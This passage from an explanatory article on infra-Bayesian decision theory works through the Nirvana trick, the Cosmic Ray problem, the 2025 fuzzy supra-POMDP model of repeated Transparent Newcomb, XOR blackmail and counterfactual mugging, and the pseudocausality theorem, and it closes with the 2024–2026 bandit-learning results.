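chance of exposing the mistake ≥ x × effect of the mistake.

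The effect is the largest difference between any event's probability under the wrong prediction and its probability under the right one. In Transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would always take both boxes. The chance of exposing the error is 0.01. The event "the agent takes only the $100" has probability 0 in the predicted histories and 0.99 if Omega predicts correctly, so the effect is 0.99. The condition therefore requires x to be at most 1/99, which makes ⊥ worth at least 99 times the best ordinary outcome.

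### The Cosmic Ray problem

An agent that gains by contradicting predictions might also gain by contradicting its own expectations. Diffractor examined this possibility with the Cosmic Ray problem, an objection to evidential decision theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. When the agent conditions on taking the better action, it concludes that something has damaged it, so that action looks bad. They explain that the conditional probability reflects what might cause the agent to take the action, which has no bearing on what the action would achieve.

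In Diffractor's version, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but either is worth 0 if cosmic rays have corrupted the agent's decision. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and believes that it would go right only because of cosmic rays. An evidential agent therefore values going right at 0 and goes left, which confirms that valuation.

The infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how its hypothesis represents the problem:

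| Hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 0.999 left without rays, 0.001 right with rays | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two distributions: certainly left without rays, or certainly right with rays | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions, one for each intended action, with a 0.001 chance that rays reverse it | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

With the first hypothesis, the agent values going left at 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006 and going right at 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. It avoids the evidential agent's mistake, but for a bad reason, since the value of going right comes from contradicting its own forecast. By the same reasoning, an agent 99.9% sure that it won't launch nuclear weapons would value launching them at 0.999 or more.

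Under the second hypothesis, going right does bring on the cosmic rays. Murphy can now choose the distribution in which the agent goes right, so the agent can't gain by surprising itself, and it correctly goes left.

The third hypothesis leaves the agent free to intend either action. If the agent goes left, the first distribution gives 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and the second gives 0.999 because it assigns going left a low probability. If the agent goes right, the first gives 0.999 and the second gives 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. Murphy picks the lower value for each action, so the agent goes right, for 0.5005 rather than 0.4006.

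For each action the agent might take, a hypothesis should therefore include at least one distribution in which that action is likely. The agent then estimates the action's consequences from such a distribution. This means the hypothesis should not assign a single probability to the agent's own action. Diffractor considers this uncertainty about the action appropriate because the agent can always act against its own forecast.

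The third hypothesis also shows a drawback of making ⊥ infinitely valuable. Each of its distributions gives the less likely action a 0.001 chance, so whichever action the agent takes, both distributions give some chance to the other. If ⊥ had infinite value, so would both left and right, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. With ⊥ worth 1, the same small chance adds only 0.001 to the value of each action.

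## Objections and repeated problems, 2022 to 2026

Replacing infinite reward with a contradiction gave the Nirvana trick a firmer mathematical basis but did not settle whether the trick explains the right choice in Newcomb's problem or merely assumes it. Readers raised this doubt in 2022 and again in 2023. Kosoy answered that the test should be whether an agent can learn to do well when it meets such problems repeatedly.

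### Evidential decision theory in disguise

A commenter on a 2022 introduction to infra-Bayesianism suggested that the agent is just an evidential decision theorist that gives zero credence to worlds where Omega is wrong. On this reading, the Nirvana trick hides an ordinary probability distribution.

The introduction's author agreed that evidential and infra-Bayesian agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. But they differ in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed heads, the evidential agent refuses to pay, however much it trusts Omega, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still considers what would have happened on tails.

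This reply doesn't cover an evidential agent that chooses a whole policy before observing anything. If that agent is certain that Omega is right, it also pays, because it values paying at $499,950 and refusing at $0. The two agents still differ in the $100 version of Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega. The evidential agent rules out every wrong prediction, so it expects $100 from taking one box when the big box is full and $1 from always taking both. The Nirvana rule excludes only the wrong predictions that the agent's actions expose, so for the infra-Bayesian agent both policies have a worst case of $1. The trick therefore assumes less than certainty that Omega is right, and in this problem that weaker assumption leaves the agent with no reason to choose correctly.

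### Deleting the wrong predictions

In 2023, a commenter on a critical review of infra-Bayesianism asked why anyone would add infinitely good cases and then ignore them, instead of deleting them. The commenter thought the infinite utility would be informative only if it arose naturally. Otherwise, in their view, the theory returns the assumptions someone put in, and its failure in Transparent Newcomb is a symptom of this.

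Kosoy replied that the trick is unnecessary in a more general version of the theory, where the probabilities of what happens next can all be zero after a wrong prediction. The 2020 results had already shown that removing Nirvana leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The sign of the reward is also a convention. Kosoy agreed with another reader that an agent planning for the best case would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions led to a reward of minus infinity.

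In the payoff table for Newcomb's problem, one can cross out every entry where the hard-coded policy differs from the agent's policy. Diffractor and Vanessa could not do this because they wanted to use only ordinary environments. Such an environment must produce some next observation even after an action that contradicts the hard-coded policy, so they used Nirvana as that observation.

The 2021 derivation partly answers the complaint that the infinite utility is artificial. In it, a contradiction gets the best possible value when the agent updates on its own action. Someone still has to choose the value of ruled-out outcomes, but Diffractor gave a reason for choosing 1 over 0 that is unrelated to Omega. The commenter is right to the extent that the derivation doesn't explain why the agent should believe in an accurate predictor. In a single worked example, the author supplies that belief.

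Kosoy's main reply about this belief was that causal and evidential decision theory also start from an agent that already knows how its world works, in whatever form the theory requires. Kosoy preferred to ask what happens when an agent has to learn. A classical reinforcement learner, which improves its behavior by trial and reward, can fail to reach the best payoff in repeated Newcomb-like games, although Kosoy said it succeeds in Newcomb's problem itself. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best payoff if the problem is pseudocausal. Kosoy added that this describes what a learner should achieve and is not yet an algorithm.

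The commenter also expected a good learner to solve problems like Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, but Kosoy doubted that any learner could. To solve such a problem, an agent must stick to its policy after seeing something that its hypothesis rules out. An agent that learns, however, has to discard that hypothesis and act on its remaining ones. Kosoy suspected that someone could prove this conflict unavoidable.

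Kosoy then corrected part of this reply. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later branch of the theory whose hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, the agent would take one box in a repeated version of the problem. It can still differ from UDT in other problems. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills box B only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box. The physicalist agent might take both, because it may not count the version of itself that pressed the other button as itself, and so may treat that version's choice as unpredictable.

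### A model with missing probability

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), the fifth post in the introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, develops the idea of vanishing probabilities into a model of repeated play.

A fuzzy supra-POMDP extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world has a hidden state, each action moves it to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. The extension replaces the fixed probabilities with a set of options, from which Murphy picks. The probabilities in an option can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a contradiction.

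The model uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so Murphy maximizes the expected loss and the agent tries to minimize that maximum. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss. If an action leads to ⊥, all the probability is missing, so the loss is 0, the best possible value.

For a Newcomb-like problem, the state stores the hard-coded policy and the observations so far. Each episode, meaning one run through the problem, works as follows:

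1. Murphy chooses any policy as the hard-coded one.
2. As long as the agent's actions agree with that policy, the agent sees what an Omega that had predicted it would show.
3. If an action disagrees with the policy, the result is ⊥ and the history stops.
4. When the episode ends, Murphy chooses a hard-coded policy for the next one.

A contradiction also cancels the losses from earlier episodes, because only complete histories count towards the expected loss.

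### XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

The 2025 post applies the model to XOR blackmail with a 1% chance of termites, $1,000,000 in damage and a demand for $1,000. The loss is 0.001 for paying the blackmailer, 1 for termite damage and 0 if neither happens.

Suppose first that the agent pays. If the hard-coded policy is also to pay, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites, and the agent hands over $1,000. In the other 1%, there are termites and no letter. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the hard-coded policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only in the 1% of cases with termites, and paying then leads to ⊥. Neither ⊥ nor the other 99% of cases adds any loss, so the expected loss is 0.

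Now suppose the agent refuses. If the hard-coded policy is also to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If the hard-coded policy is to pay, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites, and refusing leads to ⊥. In the remaining 1%, there are termites but no letter, so the expected loss is again 0.01.

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: pay | Hard-coded: refuse | Worst case |
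|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent refuses. When the reward was infinite, Murphy had to predict a refusal correctly. Here Murphy does equally well with either prediction, but the agent still chooses correctly because the wrong prediction doesn't make refusing any worse.

In the post's version of counterfactual mugging, the prize is $10,000 and the payment is $100. Winning the prize counts as a loss of 0, getting nothing as about 0.99, and paying as 1. If the agent pays and Murphy predicts this correctly, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If Murphy wrongly predicts a refusal, heads leads to ⊥, which has a loss of 0, and the agent gets nothing on tails, so the expected loss is about 0.495. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

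### Transparent Newcomb many times over

The main version of Transparent Newcomb in the 2025 post is the one Filan raised. Box A holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B only if the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. With a perfect Omega, the losses in the post are 0 for getting $1,000,000, 0.999 for getting $1,000 and 1 for getting nothing.

The better policy, taking only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, would have a loss of 0 if Omega predicted it correctly. But as in 2020, Murphy can hard-code the policy "always take both" without risking a contradiction. The worst-case loss is then 0.999, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes. Repeating the problem doesn't help, because Murphy can do this in every episode, and the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

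This changes if Omega is imperfect. Suppose Omega fills box B with probability ε even if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the box full. The agent can now get $1,001,000, so the scale shifts slightly. That outcome counts as 0, $1,000,000 as about 0.001 and $1,000 as about 0.999.

If Murphy again hard-codes "always take both", an agent with the better policy finds box B empty with probability 1 − ε and loses 0.999. With probability ε, it finds the box full and takes only that one, which leads to ⊥. If Murphy does this in all n episodes, the history avoids a contradiction with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the mean loss per episode is

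0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.989 in one episode. An agent that always takes both boxes has the same worst case, so a single episode gives no reason to prefer the better policy. A 1% error rate was enough in a single round when a contradiction earned infinite reward, but zero loss is a weaker deterrent. Over 500 episodes, the formula gives about 0.0066, while always taking both boxes still has a mean loss of 0.989.

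Murphy can do better by mispredicting in only some episodes. With k wrong predictions in n episodes, the mean loss is about

0.99ᵏ × [0.999k + 0.001(n − k)] / n.

Over 500 episodes, Murphy does best with about 99 wrong predictions, which give a mean loss of 0.073. Murphy's advantage shrinks as the number of episodes grows:

| Episodes | Always take both: worst case | Better policy: Murphy always wrong | Better policy: worst case |
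|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 500 | 0.989 | 0.0066 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | Practically 0 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | Practically 0 | 0.001 |

Over 100,000 episodes, a single wrong prediction would raise the mean loss by less than the 1% chance of a contradiction would lower it. Murphy therefore predicts correctly every time, and the agent's worst-case loss is 0.001, the same as against the real Omega.

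### When the model gives the right answer

The 2025 post defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy is also optimal if it acts as π* would in every history it can produce, given an accurate prediction.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega fails this test, as it failed the 2020 one. An agent that always takes both boxes will only ever find box B empty, and the better policy would also take both boxes in that case. The condition therefore requires the two policies to be equally good, but they aren't. With an imperfect Omega, an agent that always takes both boxes can also find box B full. The better policy would not take both boxes then, so the condition no longer requires the two policies to be equally good.

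This definition is looser than the one from 2020, which required events that are possible under one policy to be possible under any other policy that would act the same way throughout them. The version of Transparent Newcomb that depends on the empty box fails the 2020 condition but meets this one. Kosoy has since called the looser condition "stability" and kept "pseudocausality" for a stricter one that doesn't depend on the losses.

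The post's theorem covers a problem repeated forever, where each episode counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the real problem as γ approaches 1. Policies that become optimal in the model also become optimal in the real problem.

The model's worst case can never be lower than the real loss, because Murphy can always predict correctly. To show that it isn't much higher, the proof assumes the agent follows π* in every episode. By pseudocausality, any wrong prediction that raises the loss above the optimum has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Let a be the highest probability that such a prediction avoids a contradiction, which is below 1 because there are finitely many cases. If Murphy makes m harmful predictions, the history avoids a contradiction with probability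 at most aᵐ, and those m episodes carry a total weight of at most 1 − γᵐ. Murphy therefore gains little, because aᵐ is small when m is large, and 1 − γᵐ is small when m is small and γ is close to 1.

The theorem shows that the model has the right optimum, but not that an agent will find the model. According to the post, if the model is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent can achieve low regret only by converging to a policy that does well in it. Regret here is the amount by which the agent's loss exceeds the lowest worst-case loss under the true hypothesis. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior leaves the model out.

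### Programs and learning algorithms

The 2025 post compares infra-Bayesian decision theory with functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that gives the right answer in all of the post's examples. According to the post, an advantage of the infra-Bayesian theory is that a learning agent could run it as code.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box earns $10q on average and taking both earns $10(1 − q) + $1, so taking one box is better when q exceeds 0.55. The agent switched from taking both boxes to taking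 one at that threshold.

This result doesn't test the Nirvana trick or the 2025 theorem. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also let the expected reward depend directly on the agent's policy, which makes both Nirvana and ⊥ unnecessary. They acknowledge that an evidential agent also takes one box here. In their learning experiment, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms, with no predictor.

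Work on learning algorithms with proven guarantees has also concentrated on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and sees the outcome. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) attached a set of probability distributions to each arm, let an adversary choose from the set in every round, and proved an upper bound on a learner's total regret. The bound grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret per round.

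That result did not show that the learner could run in reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case with an efficient learner whose regret grows at nearly the same rate. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. Their guarantee again requires the learner's initial hypotheses to include the true one. In 2023, Kosoy thought it very likely that a learner with a good regret bound also exists for the models needed for problems like counterfactual mugging, but neither bandit result provides one.
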